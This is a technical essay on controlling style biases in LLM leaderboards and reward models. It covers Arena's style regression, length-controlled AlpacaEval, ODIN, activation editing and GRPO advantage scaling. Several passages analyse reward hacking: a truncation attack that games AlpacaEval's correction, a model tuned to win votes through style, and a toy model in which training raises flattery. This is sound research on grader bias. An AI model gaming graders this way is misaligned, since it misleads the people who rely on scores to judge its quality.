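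Such labels are harder to separate from content than a count of headers. In LMArena's example of a very negative answer, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot replies that this never happened and the question is nonsense. The reply is correct, but adjusting for tone would treat its bluntness as style.

LMArena fitted the regression once with all the features and once with only emojis and tone.

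| Feature | All features | Emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | |
| Headers | 0.0290 | |
| Lists | 0.0201 | |
| Bold | 0.0135 | |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Removing length and markdown from the regression raises the coefficient for a very positive tone by almost half, from 0.0285 to 0.0419. Because every answer has exactly one tone, comparing two tones is more informative than looking at one coefficient. If the tone features share a scale, the gap between neutral and very positive widens from 0.054 to 0.088. Enthusiastic answers are probably also longer and more formatted, so the tone coefficients include some of the effect of length when the regression omits it.

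The coefficient of 0.0285 is therefore the part of the association between enthusiasm and winning that the other listed features do not account for. If LMArena had also measured flattery, the coefficient might well have been smaller. The length coefficient may likewise include the effects of unmeasured features.

The coefficient for emojis was close to zero, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that people, unlike GPT-4, did not favour them.

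LMArena also compared tones without any correction and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. In log-odds, 64% is a lead of 0.56, about ten times the gap between the very positive and neutral coefficients in the full regression. Differences in scaling may explain some of this. Much of the rest probably arises because stronger models tend to write more enthusiastically, and only the regression separates the effect of tone from that of model strength.

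Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suspects that some of these wins came from users who asked the chatbot to make fun of them and voted for the answers that did. A single coefficient for each tone cannot represent this, because an insult's effect on the vote depends on whether the user asked for one.

Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings under the extended correction, while Claude 3.7 rose. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying that Meta had customised this version of Maverick to optimise for human preference. Its fall is consistent with it having gained votes through style.

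### How Arena uses style control now

Style control began as an alternative to the main ranking. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face from the first half of 2025 lists the two ranks in separate columns, and an early version of Grok-3 is first in one and third in the other. The style-controlled ranking has since become the default for text, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an outside tracker that labels the ranking of 28 October 2026 "style control, default view".

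The search leaderboard is an exception. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it returned to the plain Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. Style coefficients from one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another, even when the voters come from the same site.

In May 2026, Arena used the same technique on two biases unrelated to style. It had begun to turn some ordinary chats into battles halfway through, and found that voters in these battles favoured the model on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a feature for each bias to the regression. Position should be much easier to correct than length, because if the site assigns sides at random, a model's side is unrelated to the quality of its answer.

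LMArena had planned to extend sentiment control to every leaderboard category, but the changelog, which covers method changes since July 2025, does not appear to mention it.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The Arena method built on an earlier correction for an LLM judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimated what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. On AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

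The corrected version first fits this regression to the judge's verdicts, where $m$ is the model, $b$ the baseline and $x$ the instruction:

$$P(m\text{ beats }b)=\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_m\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,d_x\right).$$

The $\theta$ terms are the models' general strengths, $\Delta$ is the difference in length, and $d_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline. The $\psi$ terms let models differ in how much this difficulty affects them. The hyperbolic tangent levels off, so once an answer is much longer than the baseline's, further length adds almost nothing.

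In the second step, the researchers set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for each instruction and take the average. This correction raised the win rate of one version of GPT-4, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, from 23.6% to 38.1%. A model still scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models still turns a win rate of 30% into one of 70%, so the corrected figure can be read as a win rate.

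Each model has its own length coefficient $\phi_m$, whereas Arena's $\gamma$ is shared across models. The researchers estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, from all models together, and then fit the other coefficients one model at a time. Adding a model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the existing scores.

To validate the correction, Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's. The correction raised the rank correlation across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98, an improvement that is likely but not certain to be real (p = 0.07). Arena had no style control at the time, so its ranking still reflected its voters' own preference for length. Removing the judge's preference for length nevertheless brought the two rankings closer together, which suggests that the judge's preference was considerably stronger than the voters'.

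They also tried to game the benchmark by asking models for either concise or very detailed answers. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% with the concise prompt to 64.3% with the detailed one. After correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across all six models tested, the relative spread fell from about 25% to 10%.

The correction worked much better for some models than others. Mixtral 8x7B's corrected win rate stayed between 23.0% and 23.7% whatever the prompt. Claude 2.1's still rose from 18.2% with the concise prompt to 30.3% with the detailed one, a range of 12 points compared with 15 before the correction. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, because a model that tries to be brief can leave out things the user needs, and holding length constant in the regression doesn't restore them.

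A cleverer attack exploits the correction itself by keeping GPT-4's best answers, provided they are about as long as the baseline's, and cutting all the others to a few characters. Every loss then comes with a very short answer, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would win often at equal length. The correction therefore raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. To counter this, Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, so that the regression explains poor results by the model's strength first. The penalty reduced the attack's win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, and had almost no effect on honest entries.

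One of two simpler corrections averages the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones. It raised the correlation with Arena only to 0.95, and the truncation attack raised scores by 40.8 points under it, compared with 8.5 under the regression. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. It reached a correlation of 0.96, and truncation raised scores by only 3.6 points, the least of the three. But its scores changed more than the regression's when models were asked for brief or detailed answers. Dubois and colleagues thought their regression could also be useful in training and encouraged others to try it.

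### Prompting for detail and markdown

Arena-Hard-Auto, an LLM-judged benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, combines both approaches. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) applied Arena's regression to GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts. They controlled for length and for the number of headers, bold passages and lists per token. To test the correction, they gave models different style instructions. The scores below are Llama 3.1 70B's win rates against an older GPT-4.

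| Instruction | Raw score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| As much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| As much markdown as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| No markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |

Asking the model for detail raised its raw score by nine points, and the style correction removed the entire gain. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the corrected score through length or markdown. Results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash support this, since for both models the version with no style instruction came first after correction.

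The result for extra markdown is less reassuring, because the judge scored that version almost the same as the ordinary one but the correction put it 6.8 points behind. Scores on this benchmark typically have a margin of error of two to three points, so the gap is probably not due to chance. The instruction may have made the answers worse, and the judge's bias toward markdown may have hidden the decline. Or the correction may have subtracted too much, because these answers had about three times the usual density of headers and more than twice the usual density of bold text. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because nobody measured the quality of the answers independently.

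Style control also brought the benchmark's rankings closer to those from human votes. Across 20 models, the rank correlation between Arena-Hard-Auto and Arena's hard prompts was 0.967 without style control and 0.986 with it applied to both. But the two corrections use nearly the same features, so if both remove credit for good explanations when they correct for length, the rankings can agree closely and share the same error.

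### Loading time as a style feature

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard based on human votes. Users of a chat application occasionally compare two answers during a conversation. The leaderboard's regression includes the differences between the two answers in length, number of markdown elements and loading time.

These users strongly preferred longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth in the ranking. Controlling for markdown moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because o3 often returned plain text.

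Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people associate a delay with careful thought. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking, which reasons at length before answering, fell from second to seventh when the ranking controlled only for loading time. It ranked third with all three controls.

Controlling for loading time is questionable because it may remove some of the credit for better answers. Extended thinking makes an answer slower but can also make it better. In Scale AI's own data, the thinking versions of Claude did better on difficult questions, though not on the easier ones that made up most of the traffic.

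### Confounders and mediators

LMSYS describes length and markdown as confounders, whereas Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. A mediator is changed by the cause and then changes the outcome. In a ranking, the cause is the model that writes the answer and the outcome is the vote. Length is a mediator because the model determines how long the answer is, and that length influences the voter.

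To measure a cause's effect, you have to remove the influence of confounders, but whether to remove a mediator's influence depends on what you want to know. A ranking can measure how often people prefer a model's answers as written, or how often they would prefer them if both models wrote equally long answers. Style control estimates the second. The first may matter more to someone choosing a chatbot, who will receive the answers at their actual length.

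Even the second question is hard to answer, because the relationship between length and votes can itself be confounded. An answer may be longer because it sets out its reasoning, and it may be better because of that reasoning rather than its length. Suppose voters care only about whether an answer includes a worked derivation, which adds 1.0 to its log-odds of winning and always makes it one unit longer. A regression that includes length but not derivations will give length a coefficient of 1.0, even though voters are indifferent to length itself. If one model includes derivations in 80% of its answers and another in 20%, the first has an average lead of 0.6, and style control removes all of it. Measuring derivations would not help in this extreme case, because a regression cannot separate two features that always appear together.

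LMSYS warns that its analysis is "still observational" and gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer both longer and better. LMArena gave the same warning about tone in 2025, since a positive tone may accompany good answers. Scale AI accepts that unobserved confounders could explain the preferences it measured.

LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials in which the researchers would set the length or layout of an answer. The matched pairs of markdown and prose answers in the previous section do this for layout. Length is much harder to isolate because a longer answer has to contain something the shorter one does not.

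## Ways to turn style control into a reward

Arena's regression gives one score for each model, which suits a leaderboard, but a training reward must score each answer. During training, both answers in a comparison come from the same policy, so the policy's $+1$ and $-1$ in $X_i$ cancel and the predicted chance of winning becomes $\sigma(Z_i^\top\gamma)$, which depends only on style. If one answer wins because it is correct, this appears only in the residual, the part of the verdict that the formula fails to predict. A style-controlled reward is essentially that residual, computed for every answer.

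The length correction for AlpacaEval has a similar limitation. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* that the correction's regression requires information about which model wrote the answer and which instruction it was for, which is not available for rewards in general.

The style coefficients used to correct a judge's scores have to be estimated from that judge's own scores, preferably on answers that the policy wrote. Arena's coefficients are unsuitable because they describe human voters who compared answers from different models, and they are in log-odds rather than the judge's points. For instance, a correction based on voters who did not share GPT-4 Turbo's preference for emojis would not remove that preference.

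The simplest corrections then have the form

$$r_c(x,y)=r(x,y)-\hat b\big(\phi(y)\big),$$

where $\phi(y)$ contains the measured style features of the answer and $\hat b$ estimates how many points they are worth to this judge. Only differences between answers to the same prompt affect training, so the estimate should rest on those differences too. Suppose a policy writes long answers to coding questions and the judge happens to score coding answers generously. A regression on all the answers together would credit length with points that belong to the topic. One remedy is to subtract each prompt's average from both the scores and the features before fitting. Without it, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, a constant added to every score for a prompt can change the estimated style coefficients, although training would ignore it.

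### Subtracting an estimate from the score

The crudest method is a fixed length penalty, $r_c=r-\alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the length of the answer. Huang and colleagues tested $\alpha=0.001$ per character, a value from earlier work, so 500 extra characters lower the reward by half a point. Half a point is a lot for one reward model and negligible for another, because their scores have different scales. The penalty worsened the chatbot rankings produced by one reward model and had no effect on those produced by another.

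A developer could tune $\alpha$ to the reward model. The linear relationship between score and length disappears only when $\alpha$ equals $\mathrm{Cov}(r,|y|)/\mathrm{Var}(|y|)$, the slope of a regression of score on length. But Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *ODIN* that the covariance can keep changing during training as the policy's answers change. A penalty that was right at the start may therefore become too large or too small later.

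With several features, the penalty becomes a regression term. Lamparth and colleagues write the coefficients as

$$g=\big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r],$$

which is ordinary least squares, with $\Phi$ as the vector of features and the averages taken over the audit set. The controlled score for feature $i$ is $r-g_i\phi_i$. They prove that, on the audit set, subtracting this term removes only the coefficient for feature $i$ and leaves all the others as they were. A length correction of this kind therefore does nothing about a preference for bold text. (A slope fitted to length alone behaves differently, because it also absorbs part of the effect of any formatting that tends to come with length.)

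A linear term charges as much for the twentieth bullet as for the first. Huang and colleagues replace the straight line with a curve, using a method called locally weighted regression. To find the expected score of a 1,500-character answer, the program takes a fixed share of the scored answers, those closest to that length, and gives the nearest ones the most weight. It fits a line to them and reads off the value at 1,500. The robust version, known as LOWESS or LOESS, then reduces the weight of answers that lie far from the curve and fits again, several times over. If $\hat r(c)$ is the height of the curve at length $c$, the corrected margin between two answers is

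$$\hat\Delta(y_1,y_2)=r(y_1)-r(y_2)-\big[\hat r(c_1)-\hat r(c_2)\big].$$

Suppose a 2,000-character answer scores 5.0 and an 800-character answer scores 4.4. If the curve is at 4.9 and 4.1 at those lengths, respectively, the longer answer's expected lead is 0.8 but its actual lead is only 0.6, so the shorter answer wins by 0.2 after the adjustment.

The same procedure works for a judge that compares answers in pairs. The inverse of the logistic function turns the judge's probability into a margin, and the curve predicts that margin from the difference in length. If the judge gives the longer answer a 73% chance of being better, the margin is 1.0. If the curve predicts 0.6, subtracting it leaves 0.4, which converts back to a 60% chance. Huang and colleagues applied this to GPT-4's judgments on AlpacaEval, and the resulting ranking matched Chatbot Arena's about as well as the ranking from the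 benchmark's own length correction did.

The method needs only scores and lengths, not human labels or access to the judge's weights, and it processed 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, correction reduced the average strength of the rank correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. The fixed penalty reduced it only to 0.21, partly because it left some models preferring short answers. On RewardBench, where a reward model picks the better of two answers, combining the curve with the fixed penalty raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points. Using the curve to correct for markdown instead of length raised it by 1.86 points.

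All of this assumes that the true difference in quality between two answers is zero on average, whatever their lengths, a strong assumption that Huang and colleagues state openly. If longer answers are in fact somewhat better, subtracting the curve also removes points they deserved. One can subtract only part of the curve by first multiplying it by a constant below 1, but one can't determine the right constant from the scores alone.

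RM-Bench, another test for reward models, measures how often a reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one in three conditions. In the Easy split the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the Hard split the incorrect one does, and in the Normal split the styles match. A grader that ignored style should do about equally well on all three. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested two reward models with each kind of length correction.

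| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | +41.0 |
| GRM, fixed penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | +32.8 |
| GRM, local regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | +2.6 |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | +38.6 |
| FsfairX, fixed penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | +22.8 |
| FsfairX, local regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | −20.4 |

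Local regression made GRM almost neutral between the elaborate and plain styles. It moved FsfairX from favouring the elaborate style to favouring the plain one, yet FsfairX's average accuracy over the three splits barely changed (71.3% in both cases). Neither that average nor the high accuracy on the Hard split (80%) shows this reversal on its own.

A single curve also treats every prompt alike. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, preferred markdown much more strongly in mathematics than in creative writing. For such a judge, one coefficient would probably be too small for mathematics prompts and too large for creative writing prompts. A developer can fit separate coefficients by topic, but each estimate would then be based on fewer answers.

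### Training a separate head for style

If the developer is training the reward model anyway, the separation can take place inside it. Chen and colleagues gave their model, ODIN, two output layers, or heads, on top of the same network. One head produces a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred:

$$\mathcal L^R=-\log\sigma\Big(\big[r^Q(y_w)+r^L(y_w)\big]-\big[r^Q(y_l)+r^L(y_l)\big]\Big).$$

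By itself, this loss gives no reason for length to end up in one head rather than the other. A second loss provides one:

$$\mathcal L^L=\big|\rho(r^Q,L)\big|-\rho(r^L,L).$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ the correlation across the answers in a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head's output correlates perfectly with length and the quality head's output is uncorrelated with it. A third loss, $|W_QW_L^\top|$, pushes the weights of the two heads towards a right angle, so that they use different directions in the network's internal representation. Setting the quality head's weights to zero would satisfy both extra losses, so the researchers also fix the size of each head's weights. After training, they discard the length head and use $r^Q$ as the reward.

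On held-out human preferences, the quality head was slightly less accurate than an ordinary reward model, picking the preferred answer 69.2% of the time compared with 70.1%. The Kendall rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01.

This result is incomplete, because the quality head still seems to favor longer answers. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The quality head matched their choice in 82.4% of those pairs, but in only 45.4% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter answer. These figures imply that it chose the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model. A grader with no length bias and random errors should choose the longer answer in at most 66% of pairs, the rate in the human labels.

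This is probably because the length loss measures correlation across answers to different prompts, separately for the preferred and the rejected answers. It therefore doesn't directly constrain how the head compares a long and a short answer to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters for a policy. Computing the correlation within prompts would address this, but it requires several answers to each prompt.

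Zhang and colleagues adapted the design to bold text and lists by replacing the token count with a count of bold words or list items. Their loss trains the pattern score, $r^D$, to vary with this count and trains the quality score, $r^A$, not to, so $r^A$ is the corrected score. They write that they evaluate the corrected model with $r^D$, but this must be a slip.

Every answer has a length, but fewer than 2% of the answers in the researchers' data contained bold text. If the true figure is 1%, a batch of 128 answers contains about one with bold text, and a correlation that depends on one answer is mostly noise. The researchers therefore sorted the pairs by whether they contained bold text and skipped the correlation loss in any batch without it. The table shows the effect on the model's preference for each style pattern in matched pairs, where 50% is neutral, and on its accuracy in the four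 parts of RewardBench. Before testing, the researchers removed test pairs in which only one answer had the pattern.

| Training | Bold preferred | Lists preferred | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Bold, unsorted batches | 56.0% | | 84.2% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Bold, sorted batches | 54.5% | | 98.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
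| Bold and lists, sorted batches | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

Without sorting, the correction for bold lowered accuracy on ordinary chat by 14 points, and sorting recovered nearly all of that loss. Deleting every pair that contained formatting also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the training data and produced a clearly worse reward model.

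A second head needs preference data and a full training run, so it can't be used with a commercial judge that the developer can only send prompts to. It also needs a count for each feature. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, examine whether these counts are necessary. In their main method, the reward model uses only the hidden factors in an answer that are statistically independent of a measured cue such as length. If good explanations tend to be long, this excludes some of the factors that make them good.

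They also prove that the legitimate factors can be found without measuring any cue, by comparing several human raters and keeping what all of them respond to. The proof requires that every rater cares about every legitimate factor and that no spurious factor influences all the raters. The second condition seems unlikely to hold for length, since people generally favour longer responses.

### Editing the reward model's activations

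A third approach modifies the trained reward model's internal computation as it scores an answer, without retraining it. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The head that outputs the score takes the last layer's activations as input. If a few of these numbers carry information about formatting, one could switch them off.

Single activations usually mix many kinds of information. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, therefore use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that translates the activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in markdown and then remove the markup without changing the words. For each feature $j$, they measured how much more active it was in the markdown version than in the plain one, and ranked the features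 by

$$\text{score}_j=\frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j+\epsilon},$$

where $\bar\mu_j$ is the average difference across the pairs, $\bar\sigma_j$ measures how much the difference varies, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A high score means that the feature responds to markdown both strongly and consistently. One of the features responded to the asterisks that mark bold text. When the reward model scores a new answer, the program sets the top ten features to zero, translates the result back into activations and lets the model continue from there.

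Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, this edit raised average accuracy on the Hard split of RM-Bench by 7.3 points, but lowered it by 5.1 points on the Easy split and 1.0 on the Normal split. The average gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 42 points to 29, which suggests that the edit did not eliminate differences due to format, although Sun and colleagues conclude that it did. Removing more features might narrow the gap further, or the rest of the preference may come from later layers. The edit covers only the first ten layers because the autoencoders, which other researchers had trained on the base model, reproduced the reward model's later activations poorly.

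Even in those ten layers, the autoencoder reconstructs the activations imperfectly. Passing them through it without removing anything changed the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, depending on the layer. An error that seldom changes which answer wins would barely affect measured accuracy. But a policy responds to the size of the gaps between scores, so the error would distort the reward unless it is about the same for every answer to a prompt.

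Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler edit without an autoencoder. At each layer, they subtracted the average difference between the activations of markdown and plain answers. Accuracy fell to between 48% and 60% (guessing gives 50%), and they concluded that the autoencoder is necessary. The comparison seems unfair to simpler methods, though, because this edit subtracts the same vector from every answer, including those with no markdown to remove. A better test would remove from each answer only its own component along that direction.

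Shinoda and colleagues edit individual activations, which they call neurons, without an autoencoder. They measured five features in 500 examples from RewardBench: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words repeated from the question. For each feature, they found the neurons whose activity at the last token had the strongest positive and negative rank correlations with it. When the model scores an answer, they fix those neurons at their median values, $m^*$. The corrected margin between two answers is $r(y_1,m^*)-r(y_2,m^*)$, which estimates how they would compare if the model represented their style as identical.

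The edits changed less than 2% of the neurons and had little effect on style preferences in RM-Bench. The gap between Easy and Hard narrowed from 41.0 to 38.6 points for GRM and widened slightly, from 38.6 to 39.9, for FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues present avoiding a large loss on the Easy split as an advantage over length corrections, but a method that leaves the bias nearly intact will avoid that loss anyway. The effect may be small because they chose the number of neurons by searching for the settings that worked best on the RewardBench sample. If the better answers in that sample also tend to have the favoured style, a strong edit would lower the model's accuracy.

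*BiasReducer* changes only the last step. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, start from the fact that the score is a weighted sum of the final activations, $r=w^\top h+b$. They train a small encoder to recognise predefined attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). Natural differences between answers and deliberate rewrites, for example longer and shorter versions of the same answer, show the encoder what each attribute looks like. They then find the direction $C$ in which the activations vary together with the attribute, and reduce the weight that the head gives to it:

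$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C+\epsilon}\,C.$$

If we ignore the tiny $\epsilon$, the score depends on that direction $(1-\lambda)$ times as much as before. With $\lambda=1$ the score no longer changes along $C$, and $\lambda$ above 1 would reverse the preference. For a new set of answers, the program ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies the edits for the top-ranked attributes. This step uses no preference labels, so a developer could in principle repeat it as the policy's answers change.

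The version that combines several edits raised accuracy by 8.3 points on the Hard split of RM-Bench, averaged over five reward models, and by 18.0 points on a set of Arena votes selected for conflicts between style and preference. Both tests penalise a bias towards elaborate style but not a bias against it. FsfairX with local regression, for example, would also have done very well on the Hard split. This matters here because the method chooses the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy too much on a validation set, which need not be the value that makes the model neutral.

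These three methods require access to the grader's internals and were tested on reward models that output a single number. One could similarly edit the activations of an open-weight language model prompted to act as a judge. With a judge behind a commercial interface, one can correct only its input or output.

### Changing the text that the judge reads

The input can be corrected by removing the style before the judge sees the answer. If $T$ is a program that strips markdown, the controlled score is

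$$r_c(x,y)=r\big(x,T(y)\big).$$

This requires no coefficient and no assumption about how quality relates to formatting. Two answers that differ only in their markup become the same text, so a consistent judge gives them the same score. The reward would also be free of the error in the sleep example, where any mistake in the estimated value of a list changed how often the policy wrote one.

The guarantee covers only markup. Stripping the bullets and header from the sleep advice leaves three short lines under a stray title, while the prose version is a complete sentence. A judge may still score the two differently, and it may now mark the list down for reading badly. Some markup also carries meaning. A table can be impossible to follow without its columns, and code can stop working if it loses its indentation.

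Sun et al. and Zhang et al. both removed formatting from answers to measure a bias. The same pairs of answers could also be used to estimate the coefficient for subtracting that bias from the reward. The difference $r(x,y)-r(x,T(y))$, where $T(y)$ is the answer with its formatting removed, is the effect of markup on one answer's score. Its average over many answers estimates the effect of markup with the words held constant, which a regression on ordinary answers cannot do. The estimate still counts any real gain in readability as bias, and it requires a second call to the judge for every answer in the sample.

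A more thorough approach is to have a language model rewrite every answer in one neutral style before the judge scores it. This could even out tone and sentence length as well as markup. But the judge would then score the rewriter's text, so the policy could be rewarded for an answer whose mistake the rewriter corrected, or lose reward because the rewriter dropped a useful qualification. Developers would need to check the rewrites, since Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed at the simpler task of lengthening answers for *Judging the Judges*.

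One can also leave the answers as they are and compare only those whose style matches, as the Normal split of RM-Bench does. In DPO, this means pairing answers only if both have lists or neither does. In GRPO, the program could compare each answer's score with the average score of the answers in its group that share its format. Matching avoids both coefficients and rewriting, but four yes-or-no features define 16 combinations, so many answers in a group of eight would have no match. Length has no natural categories, and with wide ranges the judge could still reward length differences within each range.

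Stripping, rewriting and matching all make the reward independent of the layout they neutralise. This keeps the policy from learning to add lists just to raise the judge's score, but also from learning when a list would help the reader.

### Standardising a corrected group

Once each answer has a controlled score, GRPO standardises the scores within the group to get the advantages from which the policy learns. For example, a group might contain four answers to one prompt, with a correction of 0.25 points per list item.

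| Answer | Judge's score | List items | Controlled score | Advantage, judge's score | Advantage, controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 6.5 | 1.41 | 0.30 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 6.0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 | 1.51 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 6.0 | −1.41 | −0.90 |

The correction changes the answer that training reinforces most from A, which had the highest judge score, to C, which has the highest controlled score. Best-of-N selection would likewise return C instead of A. Answer B, which the judge scored the same as C, now ranks with D. B's new rank is right if the judge was rewarding the bullets themselves, but wrong if the list made B a better answer.

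Neither C nor D contains a list, so the correction doesn't change their scores, and C stays one point ahead. Yet the difference between their advantages grows from 1.41 to 2.41. The advantage calculation divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which falls from 0.71 for the judge's scores to 0.41 for the controlled scores, so every remaining point counts 1.7 times as much. The push the policy gets towards whatever put C ahead of D grows by the same factor, whether that was sound reasoning or an opening compliment.

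This effect grows as the correction removes more of the spread. If a least-squares fit on style explains a share $R^2$ of the variance within a group, the weight of the remaining differences grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-R^2}$. The factor is about 1.4 when style explains half the variance and 2 when it explains three quarters.

When the answers in a group differ in almost nothing except style, there is no practical limit to how much standardisation can magnify the remaining score differences. Suppose the controlled scores are 7.02, 7.00, 7.00 and 6.98. Differences this small can easily arise when the reward is the judge's expected score, and they may be pure noise. Their standardised advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as for the judge's original scores in the group above, where the gaps were fifty times as large.

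A developer can avoid this by dividing the controlled scores by the standard deviation of the original ones. In the example, the advantages become 0.18, −0.53, 0.88 and −0.53, and the difference between C and D stays at 1.41. This weakens the overall training signal, which is reasonable if much of the original signal was about bullets. In training with a KL penalty, lowering $\beta$ to restore the signal's strength would again give extra weight to every difference that the correction left in the scores because, as Lamparth and colleagues note, dividing $\beta$ by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the reward by it.

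## Why optimisation can move to unmeasured cues

Style control lowers the reward for measured features and leaves the judge's other preferences in place. Whether the policy then relies more on those preferences depends on how often measured and unmeasured features occur together in its answers and on how much training changes the policy. Both conditions can be stated exactly in a small model with two style features. The model is invented for illustration, although Lamparth and colleagues analyse similar ones.

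### A judge with two style preferences

Suppose that a judge scores each answer to a prompt as

$$r=q+a_1s_1+a_2s_2.$$

Here $q$ is true quality, $s_1$ is a measured style feature, such as the amount of list formatting, and $s_2$ is an unmeasured cue, such as flattery. The weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the judge's biases. Under the reference policy, $q$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ each have a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between $s_1$ and $s_2$ is $\rho$, and $q$ is independent of both.

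The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If $z=(q,s_1,s_2)$, $w=(1,a_1,a_2)$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, the log of the new density is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z+\tfrac1\beta w^\top z=-\tfrac12\Big(z-\tfrac{\Sigma w}{\beta}\Big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Big(z-\tfrac{\Sigma w}{\beta}\Big)+\text{const}.$$

This is another Gaussian with the same covariance and mean $\Sigma w/\beta$. Training therefore shifts the average of each feature by that feature's covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$.

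Without a correction, quality rises by $1/\beta$, list formatting by $(a_1+\rho a_2)/\beta$ and flattery by $(a_2+\rho a_1)/\beta$. Of the increase in flattery, $a_2/\beta$ comes from the judge scoring flattery higher. The remaining $\rho a_1/\beta$ comes from the judge scoring lists higher, because training the policy to use more lists also increases the features that tend to accompany them.

The analyst, who has not measured flattery, regresses the score on list formatting alone. The slope is $a_1+\rho a_2$, so it includes some of the judge's liking for flattery, just as LMArena's tone coefficients grew when its regression left out length. After subtraction, the controlled score is

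$$r_c=q+a_2(s_2-\rho s_1).$$

This score has no covariance with $s_1$, so list formatting stays at its reference level. Flattery still rises, by $a_2(1-\rho^2)/\beta$.

### When the cue grows

The table shows the shifts for $a_1=1$, $a_2=0.6$ and $\beta=1$, in standard deviations of the reference policy. Quality rises by 1 in every case.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Lists, judge's score | Lists, controlled score | Flattery, judge's score | Flattery, controlled score |
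|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| −0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

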